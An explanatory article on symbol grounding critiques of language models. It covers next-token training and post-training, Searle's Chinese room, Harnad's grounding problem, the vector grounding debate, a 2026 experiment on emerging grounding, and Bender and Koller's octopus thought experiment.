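# Symbol grounding critiques of language models and how their predictions fared

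## How text-only language models are trained, and what is disputed about them

Symbol grounding critiques of language models are arguments that a computer system that learns from text alone cannot learn what words mean, because its training never connects the words to anything outside the text. The arguments draw on older work in philosophy and cognitive science. They became a public dispute among language researchers in 2020, when the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about a very intelligent octopus that reproduces the patterns of human messages without any experience of life on land. Bender told Quanta Magazine, for a 2025 oral history of the field, that they wrote the paper to end a recurring argument on Twitter, but that the argument continued.

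Some critics also predicted what such systems would be unable to do. Those predictions are easier to check than the claim about meaning, but judging either requires some knowledge of how the systems learn.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The models at issue work on tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks or single characters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2, an OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. That vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so GPT-2 can assign a probability to any string, including misspellings and nonsense.

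Given a run of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a whole text:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, and the vertical bar means "given". During training, developers run the model on real text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

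*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a fill-in-the-blank example: "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____", where the missing word is "Bob". The illustration below uses the last three words of the completed sentence, "her friend Bob", with invented probabilities and the assumption that each word is a single token.

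| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| her | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| friend | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Bob | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The three losses add up to 2.30, an average of 0.77 per token. Training then nudges the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in the direction that lowers the loss. If this raises the probability of "friend" from 0.25 to 0.50, the average loss falls to 0.54. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens this way.

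Researchers often report perplexity, which is the number e raised to the average loss. For the table it is about 2.15, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.15 equally likely options. Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. The previous best was 35.8, by GPT-2.

A model has to make some use of the previous sentence to give "Bob" a probability of 0.80. The calculation involves only a token and a probability, not a person called Bob. Both sides of the dispute accept this description, but they disagree about what a system must acquire to reach a low loss.

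Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks that people demonstrate in writing, because doing so improves prediction. Their web text contained French phrases with English translations beside them, and a model that could translate a little would predict those passages better. Brown and colleagues later found that lower loss went with better results across a broad range of language tasks. A critic can accept all of this and still argue that the model has learned only patterns among words, however rich those patterns are.

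Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes nearly the opposite view in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He treats training better predictors as the main source of progress in AI and describes the other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence it produces. He published loss figures for OpenAI's models to support shared measurement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

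The test set behind those figures comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so a steep fall in perplexity there is good evidence that the models predict code better, but weak evidence about cheese, colours or anything else central to the grounding debate. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about, and that letting a model reason in writing before it answers greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity.

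### What post-training, images and tools add

This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text. If given a question, it may write an answer or more questions in the same style, since both are common on web pages. A user of GPT-3 therefore had to write a prompt that made the wanted answer the likely continuation, for instance by putting a few solved examples first.

Post-training turns such a model into one that follows instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors as labelers, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the labelers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts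 which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, using the reward model to supply the score.

The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively, which is tiny compared with the pretraining data, but the effect was large. Labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times bigger. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The most likely explanation for such a large effect from so little data is that post-training mostly brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. If so, a base model may fail a test because of how the tester asked the question.

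The rankings also matter to the grounding debate because they draw on labelers' experience of the world. A labeler who ranks answers about cheese has handled cheese, and the ranking carries a faint trace of that experience into the model. InstructGPT reads and writes only text, but it has learned from more than text prediction, so it falls outside the class of system that the strictest form of the critique describes. This doesn't settle how much the trace is worth. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it gave as one reason for the model's false answers that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". The scores reflected what labelers preferred, which was not necessarily true. Developers can also base the reward on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, which depends on something other than opinion.

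A multimodal model, one that handles more than one kind of data, converts a picture into a series of internal values and processes them together with the words, so its training includes regularities between the word "cheese" and what cheese looks like. GPT-3's developers, Brown and colleagues, wrote that models like GPT-3 "are not grounded in other domains of experience", and gave video and physical contact with the world as examples of what was missing. They proposed adding images and learning from human judgments as remedies. The critics and the developers both saw a gap, but they disagreed about how serious it was and whether more text would narrow it.

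Tools also let a language model receive information from outside while it is in use. The model writes a search query or code, and a separate program runs it and returns the result, often as text. Unlike a fixed training set, that result depends on conditions outside the model at that moment.

### From BERT to the models of 2026

All the early models in the debate are transformers, a type of neural network Google researchers introduced in 2017. BERT, also from Google, appeared in October 2018 and was the system many researchers had in mind when they first argued about understanding. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the tokens in a passage, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another. Both tasks need only text,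 and the loss on the missing words is the one described above.

| Model | Released | What it learned from | Text-only? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40 gigabytes of text from web pages | Yes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia | Yes |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model, then demonstrations and human rankings | Text in and out, but with human ratings |
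| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Accepts text and images | No |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Accepts text, images, audio and video | No |

The last two rows are examples from a wider group. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beside new models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking. Even Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, handles four kinds of input and calls tools, according to Meta's description in ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026).

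This move away from text-only training makes the old predictions hard to test. If Fable 5.2 correctly answers a question about melting cheese, that cannot refute a claim about systems that learn from text alone, because training on pictures or ratings may have helped. The answer doesn't show whether it did. GPT-3, as Brown and colleagues first tested it, is a much weaker model but a far better test case because it was trained only on text.

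### The words in dispute

Brown and colleagues mention that GPT-3 had trouble with the question "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" The *form* of that question is what people can observe, such as the letters on the page or the sounds in the air. Bender and Koller define *meaning* as the relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking. Other writers use the word for standing meaning, the contribution an expression makes in every context where people use it. *Reference*, a narrower concept than either, is the relation between the word "cheese" and the actual cheese.

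*Grounding* is a connection between a symbol, or a system's internal state, and something outside language. Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, wanted this connection to run through the senses. Others accept weaker connections, so calling a system "grounded" is unclear unless the kind of connection is specified. A *world model* is a system's internal representation of the state of some domain, which it uses to produce its outputs. For the fridge question, it might be an internal quantity that tracks how cold the cheese is and affects the answer.

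*Understanding* has no agreed definition. Critics usually mean at least a grasp of meaning, in one of the senses above, while some of their opponents mean the ability to use words correctly and reliably. Much of the dispute arises because people switch between these definitions without noticing.

### Three questions

Much of the debate conflates three questions that need different evidence: what a model can do, what it represents internally, and whether it understands. Researchers test what a model can do by setting tasks and counting correct answers. To find out what it represents, they may train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given property from the model's internal activity, or change that activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Whether a model understands depends on the definition of understanding as much as on any measurement, so two people who agree on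 every experimental result can still disagree about it.

Researchers easily confuse the question of what a model can do with the question of how it does it. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, recalled in Quanta Magazine's history that he gave GPT-3 logic problems, expecting it to fail and reveal that it was merely memorising. After several attempts he told his group that the model was much more than a party trick. His suspicion was about how GPT-3 worked, but his test measured what it could do. Ray Mooney, of the University of Texas at Austin, kept the two questions separate. He still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of how to process language, but he admits he had not realised what such a model could do with enough data.

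Suppose a text-only model answers the fridge question correctly, and still answers correctly when the questioner swaps cheese for butter or the fridge for a hot car. This shows that the model can handle at least questions of this kind, but not what it represents. It may hold something like a temperature for each object and work out the consequence, or it may have absorbed many associations between foods, places and the verb "melt". Only work on the model's internals could distinguish these possibilities. On Bender and Koller's account, the model does not understand the question in either case, because its training gave it forms and never the intents behind them. Someone who counts competent use as understanding would say that it does.

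A model can also fail a test even when it contains the information needed to pass. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it reported that the model might claim not to know the answer to a question phrased one way, then answer correctly when the phrasing changed slightly. A tester who tried only the first phrasing would have recorded a failure.

For the same reason, "it does not understand" does not by itself imply "it will get the fridge question wrong". That inference also requires the premise that nothing can answer such questions reliably without understanding them. A critic who leaves this premise out has made no prediction about the fridge, so a correct answer doesn't count against their claim. If a critic accepts the premise and a text-only model does answer reliably, the critic is wrong about something, because either the model understands or the premise is false.

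## The symbol grounding problem

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), by the philosopher John Searle, makes the best-known case that a machine could answer every question correctly and still understand nothing. Searle was attacking a view he called strong AI, which holds that a computer running the right program literally understands. His example was a set of programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. If a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, a human reader infers that he didn't eat it. Schank wanted his programs to draw the same conclusion.

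### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters. The rulebook specifies which characters to pass back, and it identifies every character by its shape alone. Searle doesn't know it, but the sheets contain a story and some questions, and he is returning answers. The rules are so good that Chinese readers outside cannot distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. His argument can be set out in four steps:

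1. A computer program consists entirely of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape.
2. A person can follow those rules by hand. If running the program were enough to produce understanding, the person would come to understand too.
3. Searle follows the rules in the room and understands no Chinese.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what a single character meant. A defender can insist that a second system, now running in Searle's head, understands Chinese without his being aware of it. Searle thought that the only reason to believe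 in this second system was its good answers, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. His objection is fair, but his own ignorance of Chinese is also weak evidence, because he cannot introspect the second system.

The robot reply matters more for the later debate. Its defenders grant that the program in the room doesn't understand, and propose putting the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols are connected to the things they stand for. Searle pointed out that this gives up strong AI, since they admit that understanding takes more than a program. He also denied that the robot would understand. If some of the characters reaching him came from the robot's camera, and some that he sent out moved its arms, he would still be matching shapes, with no idea what the robot saw or did. Someone who thinks understanding depends on the connection to the world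 will reply that the robot has that connection and the man inside it doesn't, so his ignorance doesn't show that the robot fails to understand.

### Harnad's dictionary and the zebra

Stevan Harnad took up the robot reply and tried to make it work. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean something to the machine itself, rather than only to the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that this question is narrower than Searle's, because a system might have meaningful internal states without understanding anything. Harnad criticized only systems built from symbols and rules, and he believed the problem had a solution.

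Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Someone who already speaks English might just manage it, as codebreakers do with unknown scripts, by drawing on that language and their knowledge of the world. For a learner with no language at all, every definition leads only to more characters that need defining, which Harnad compared to a merry-go-round the learner can never leave.

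Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses. An *iconic representation* is an internal copy of the pattern that an object casts on the sensory surfaces, such as the outline of a horse on the retina. A system can use iconic representations to compare two shapes and judge how alike they are. But it can't name objects with these alone, because horses seen from different sides and distances produce endlessly varied patterns, which blend into those of cows and donkeys. To name a horse, the system also needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else. The system learns these features by trying to sort things and finding out when it is wrong. Harnad suggested that neural networks could do this learning.

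Suppose a system has learned to pick out horses and stripes in this way, and has attached the names "horse" and "stripes" to the two categorical representations. If someone then tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. The description grounds the word "zebra" through language alone, because it combines two names that are already connected to the world.

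The zebra example shows that Harnad never required every word to have its own sensory experience. In *Vector Grounding?*, a post on his blog, Harnad (2023) wrote that he and his colleagues had found that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. The learner has to ground those words directly, by being able to recognise and handle the things they refer to, and can learn the rest from definitions. On this view, a text-only model has more definitions than any human could read but no directly grounded words, so more text wouldn't help.

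### From symbols to vectors

Harnad was writing about programs like SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT from 1968. SHRDLU followed typed commands such as "Pick up a big red block" in a simulated world of blocks. Winograd wrote the rules that linked "red" and "block" to features of that simulation. The symbols were arbitrary, so he could have renamed the one for "block" throughout the program without changing how it behaved.

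A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers learned in training rather than set by hand. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "horse" is probably close to the one for "zebra" and far from the one for "invoice". The vectors are not arbitrary, since they reflect how people use the words.

This answers one old complaint, that the programmer had supplied all the structure, but the learner still connects symbols only to other symbols. A language model receives each token as an index number, and developers could shuffle those numbers before training and get an equivalent model. Everything it learns comes from how the tokens occur together. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a model is stuck on a "carousel of numbers" instead of symbols, and they call this the *vector grounding problem*. Harnad sees even less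 of a change, because he considers vectors just more symbols, which a computer can manipulate without grasping what they stand for. Philosophers who think a word's relations to other words can constitute its meaning would reject this conclusion.

Harnad had expected neural networks to connect symbols to the things they refer to by learning from sensory input. A text-only model uses a similar technique but learns only from text.

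### Five kinds of grounding

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which Coelho Mollo and Millière found researchers using in five ways.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it stands for | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word or concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the movement of kicking |
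| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | A medical program looking up symptoms in its database |

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Relational grounding links symbols only to other symbols, which is the circularity Harnad wanted to escape. They even reject sensorimotor grounding, which they take to be Harnad's own solution, because linking the word "horse" to an internal image of a horse joins one representation to another and doesn't explain why the image is about horses. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but regards the vector grounding problem as unsolved.

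Harnad objected that his critics had missed his point. By grounding he meant the ability to recognise and manipulate actual apples, which is a relation to the apples rather than to a picture in the head. That answers the charge that his solution never connects symbols to the world. But it leaves open the harder question of what makes a system's word mean "apple" rather than "apple or wax fruit", since a system that recognises apples may also respond to wax fruit.

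### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an internal state refers to something in the world when it meets two conditions. The *information condition* is that the state carries information about the thing, possibly through a long and indirect chain. The *selection condition* is that evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed. They summarise this account in a 2026 blog post with the same title as the paper.

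The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but nothing selected them for that purpose, so on this account they don't represent it. The selection condition also allows for mistakes. A state that persisted because it tracked apples misrepresents wax fruit when wax fruit triggers it.

A text-only model could meet the information condition because people write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. The model's link to the world is indirect, through other people, but people also get most of their knowledge of quarks and ancient cities from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model's complete dependence on such indirect links differs substantially from the biological case.

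They rely mainly on post-training to meet the selection condition. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, its success depends on facts about the world. Suppose a model gets a reward for naming Canberra as the capital of Australia. The internal states that helped it do so persist because they carry information about Australia, and so come to refer to Australia.

The argument's weak point is the reward. If the labelers all believed that Australia's capital was Sydney, the same process would favour "Sydney", which suggests that it selects states for tracking what labelers believe. OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had no source of truth supports this objection. The argument is stronger where the reward comes from running a program that the model wrote, although the facts involved are then mostly about computers.

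More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text prediction alone may sometimes be enough for grounding. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the positions of the pieces, because that helps it predict the next move. They think this is most plausible in domains with strict formal rules, so it is unclear how far the argument extends to everyday things such as horses and cheese.

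If this account is right, images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to refer to things. A model that receives pixels may learn only patterns among pixels, and a language model that passes commands to a separate robot controller gains nothing from the robot's movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more interested in recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training links seeing, acting and succeeding. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) also argues that grounding does not require a body, and that a software agent can get the feedback it needs from a digital environment.

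One objection is that the two conditions are too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the blog post, noted that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can probably accept this, because they claim only that some internal states are about things in the world. They explicitly do not claim that a system with these states has a mind or understands language. Their account therefore does not refute Searle's conclusion about understanding, even if it solves a version of Harnad's problem.

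### Solving the problem or getting around it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models don't solve the grounding problem at all. They get around it by using text whose authors had already solved it. To make this precise, the paper compares two routes from a question to a set of statements about the world. For a person in situation *h*, P_human(*h*) is the set of statements that a well-informed human could draw from reliable texts. P_AI(*h*) is the set that a reader would draw from the model's output. The model's answer is sound when the human set contains everything in the model's set:

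P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

Their example is a question about the main inputs to photosynthesis, where the set of human answers is light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, while a model that includes soil in its answer has hallucinated.

The framework gives humans a link that models lack in both training and use, an arrow labelled *experience* that runs directly from a person to the world. When people write that Paris is the capital of France, they draw on perception and action, and they belong to a community that can ask them to justify the claim. A model, on this view, learns only that people write this sentence in certain contexts. Floridi and colleagues call this epistemic parasitism and apply the idea to Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. They argue that "inheritance is not possession", because even if some of a model's internal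 states do track the world, they do so only because human authors tracked it first.

Both sides agree that a text-only model is connected to the world only through human writers. They disagree about whether a system with only this kind of connection can refer to things. People can refer to quarks without ever seeing one, but they have handled plenty of other objects. Harnad similarly says that blind people can learn about colour from the sighted because they have already grounded enough words in their own touch, hearing and movement.

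Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes the middle position that models may have a derivative form of reference, which depends on human practice and falls well short of human reference. "Derivative" is a good description, but it leaves open how much of human reference the models lack.

The arrow is missing because Floridi and colleagues drew the diagram that way, and their mathematics doesn't show that meaning requires it. Their claim that hallucinations are inevitable doesn't follow from their definitions either. A refusal yields the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so a model that declined to answer whenever it was unsure could meet their criterion for soundness without any contact with the world.

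They are also stricter than Harnad. They classify camera images and robot sensor readings as further representations, which lack the experience a human has. But the human retina also delivers signals to be processed, so the argument has to rest on experience itself. They leave open whether some future robot could qualify, whereas Harnad would be ready to believe that an autonomous robot understood what it said if it remained indistinguishable from a person over a lifetime. He ruled this out for any version of ChatGPT that remained "just a wordbot".

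### An experiment on how grounding emerges

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made part of this dispute measurable. The group, led from the University of Michigan, first released the experiment in October 2025. They trained small models from scratch to predict the next token in CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening at the time, such as a child running to a toy box.

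These notes stood in for the environment. The researchers gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The "book" in a scene description and the "book" that a child says therefore had different index numbers, and nothing built into the model connected them.

The test measured whether a scene helped the model predict the matching spoken word. In one example, the notes say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this", with the next word left for the model to predict. The researchers compared the model's surprisal at the spoken "book" with its surprisal when the notes mentioned a toy instead. Surprisal is the same quantity as the loss on a single token. They called the average difference the *grounding information gain*:

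gain = average of (surprisal after a mismatched scene − surprisal after the matching scene)

As a hypothetical example, if the model gave "book" a probability of 0.10 after the matching scene and 0.02 after the toy, the surprisals would be 2.30 and 3.91, and the gain would be 1.61. The test covered 100 common nouns in ten contexts each.

The gain grew during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a state-space model, which is a newer type of network. It barely appeared in LSTMs, an older type that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of it. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that LSTMs can't look up an earlier token by its content.

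The researchers also checked whether the models had just memorised which scene words and spoken words tend to appear together. Early in training, co-occurrence counts explained much of the variation in gain between words. Later they explained less, while the gain kept rising. Co-occurrence alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, though the check doesn't rule out subtler statistical patterns in the text.

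The researchers looked for the mechanism in attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In the middle layers they found heads that pass information from the scene word to the point where the model predicts the spoken word. When they switched off these heads, about seven on average, after 20,000 training steps, surprisal rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. This intervention is the strongest part of the study because it shows that the models use these heads to make the prediction.

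A second version replaced the notes with photographs. A separate network trained only on images converted each photograph into a set of vectors, and the language model learned from dialogues about the photographs. The effect was smaller. Disabling the corresponding heads late in training raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 for random heads.

Wu and colleagues present their results as evidence that symbol grounding can emerge in language models, and say that their causal approach is in line with Harnad's. This claim is too strong for the CHILDES version, where the "environment" consists of words that a transcriber typed, so the model learned to match one vocabulary with another. A learner with two Chinese dictionaries in different scripts could do the same without ever connecting a symbol to anything but other symbols. They acknowledge that this version can be seen as a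 study of *symbol binding*, meaning how symbols become connected to each other.

Adding photographs brings the model closer to Harnad's standard, because a network that extracts visual features and links them to the word "horse" does something like what his categorical representations do. It still falls short because it cannot handle a horse, approach one or discover its mistakes by acting. Floridi and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, reject even this version because pixels are representations too. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask whether training had selected the features for tracking horses or only for predicting the dialogue. In any case, this model is no longer text-only.

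## The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), applied the symbol grounding problem to systems that learn by predicting text. They were responding to researchers and journalists who had begun to write that models such as BERT "understand" language. They accepted that these models were useful, but argued that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The argument applies to any kind of network and any amount of text.

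### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller write the relation between form and communicative intent as a set of pairs. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of intents. E × I then contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent, and meaning is the part of it that holds for real speakers:

M ⊆ E × I

A pair (e, i) belongs to M when people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting somebody to open a window. To *understand* an expression is to recover i from e. An intent is always about something outside language, but that thing can be abstract, such as a bank account or a situation the speaker imagines.

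A second relation covers standing meaning, which stays the same in every context:

C ⊆ E × S

Here S is the set of standing meanings. Linguists disagree about what these are, but the paper requires only that a standing meaning have an interpretation, such as a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. So C also links language to something outside language.

Conversation uses both relations. A speaker starts with an intent and picks an expression whose standing meaning suits it. The listener recovers the standing meaning, then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about the speaker. In one of the paper's examples, a listener hears that a photographer asked someone to "do a Napoleon" and has to work out that this means posing with one hand inside the coat.

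Bender and Koller also warn against confusing intent with truth, since speakers can lie or be mistaken. By their definition, a listener who grasps what a liar wants people to believe has understood the lie. Their definition also leaves out consciousness, so their question is narrower than Searle's.

### The three stages of the octopus story

Two fluent English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O cannot see the islands and knows no English, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns. Over time, O learns to predict B's replies accurately and notices which words appear in similar contexts. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

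At first A sends small talk. O can probably keep the conversation going, because such messages have a mainly social purpose and only need to be coherent. Bender and Koller thus concede that a learner with no access to meaning can hold a convincing conversation.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult and try it. But it recognises that the message resembles earlier ones about nails and mangos, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and it sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, because she assumes that anyone writing English means something by it and supplies the meaning herself. Since readers do this, their satisfaction is weak evidence that the writer understood anything.

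Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say O would fail because the task requires an accurate mapping between words and real things. When they prompted GPT-2 with the same emergency, it produced useless advice.

The bear is the most memorable stage of the thought experiment, but not the clearest test of whether the octopus understands words. Bender and Koller acknowledge that the task also takes reasoning and creative thinking, so a bad answer might come from a lack of either. A person who knows what "bear" and "stick" mean could also fail to think of a weapon.

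### Java code and unpaired photographs

To isolate the problem of learning meaning, Bender and Koller added two simpler cases. The first uses Java, a programming language whose expressions are nearly unambiguous. The paper treats a Java program's meaning as the function that turns its inputs into outputs. A model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. The tester then asks it what a given program will output.

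In the other case, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The tester shows it a photograph and asks, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" Or the tester says that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", then asks which part of the picture is cute.

Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous and say that this is the point. In her slides for the conference talk, which she reused in a University of Washington course lecture, *Neural language models*, Bender wrote, "It's unfair because the training data is insufficient for the task". They argue that the data lack the other half of each pair, which is the program's behaviour in one test and the thing in the picture in the other.

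In the photograph case, a text-only model cannot point to a dog, and this is the clearest example of its limits. But O never has to point to anything, because everything A asks for travels along the cable as text. The photograph case therefore doesn't show that O would give bad advice.

### The argument in steps

The paper's reasoning can be set out as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, either intents (M) or standing meanings (C).
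2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
3. Expressions alone carry too little information for a learner to reconstruct either relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.
5. People constantly form new intents about a changing world. A learner without meaning could answer them all only by memorising infinitely many replies.
6. Without such a memory, giving useful replies requires connecting words to the world.
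7. Therefore a language model will eventually give itself away in conversation.

The first four steps make a claim about what a system can learn, and the last three add a claim about how it will behave. Step 6 is a *bridging premise*, the assumption that a system will fail this task because it does not understand. Searle made no such assumption, since the answers from his room were perfect. Bender and Koller argue that a learner with access only to form would never become that good.

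Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an analysis of the dispute, quotes messages that Bender and Koller wrote in an online chat during the conference. Bender wrote that "the point isn't really whether O could fool A". She wanted to show what is missing from O's input. Koller defended the claim about behaviour and agreed that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had seen only form. Good advice about bears from a new model would be some evidence against Koller's claim, but Bender's could still be true.

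### What the definition settles

Bender and Koller expected readers to object that meaning is something other than what they had defined. They replied that their definition was as general as they could make it, and that it captured one crucial point, the link between form and something outside language. They rejected the idea that a sentence's meaning is its underlying grammatical structure. A system might learn that structure from text alone, but they argued that equating it with meaning would ignore the main function of language, which is to convey intents.

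The argument risks making its conclusion true by definition. According to Michael, Bender has called it a "category error" to credit a system that has seen only form with an understanding of meaning. If that were the whole argument, no experiment could count against it, and it would have no implications for what such a system can do. But the paper also claims that form alone is "not sufficient signal" to learn M or C. This could be false even under the paper's definition, because what people say carries information about the things they discuss. The third step, about how much information text carries, therefore matters most.

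Another objection is that "meaning" and "understanding" are too broad for a yes-or-no answer. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) describes the mistake of treating such a term as the name of a single thing when it covers several loosely related ones. Bender and Koller partly agree, writing that BERT "has probably learned something about meaning", in the way that grammar or similarity between words captures something about it, but they call the result an incomplete reflection of actual meaning. This view is more moderate than their abstract suggests, and it leaves open how much a model can learn.

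Rejecting the definition altogether means adopting another theory of meaning. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) finds that researchers disagree partly because some are thinking of referential semantics, which concerns how words relate to things, and others of inferential semantics, which concerns what can be inferred from what. On a purely inferential theory, the first step of the octopus argument is false.

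Bender and Koller also deny that a network's internal representations could be meanings. They argue that the representations can't be standing meanings because they lack interpretations, and can't be intents because they aren't enough to build a coconut catapult correctly. The second reason depends on what a system can do, so it would no longer hold if a model's representations were good enough to guide the building of a catapult.

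### How much information text carries

Even if the data contain only expressions, it doesn't follow from that alone that nobody could learn meaning from them. As Michael points out, researchers routinely infer things that never appear in their data. He gives the example of a hidden Markov model, in which a sequence of unseen states generates a sequence of visible symbols. A learner may recover the pattern of states from the symbols alone, without being given anyone else's names for the states. Matching the learned states to the real ones then takes only a little extra information. Michael admits that the learner in this example has a big advantage, because it is given in advance the kind of process that produced the data.

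Michael applies the idea to colour. Suppose that O, still underwater, has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. O doesn't know what any of those six terms mean. It then swims to the surface and asks A to demonstrate them. After six demonstrations it can use "green" and "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown it either colour. Michael says O learned the meaning of "lavender" partly underwater and partly on land.

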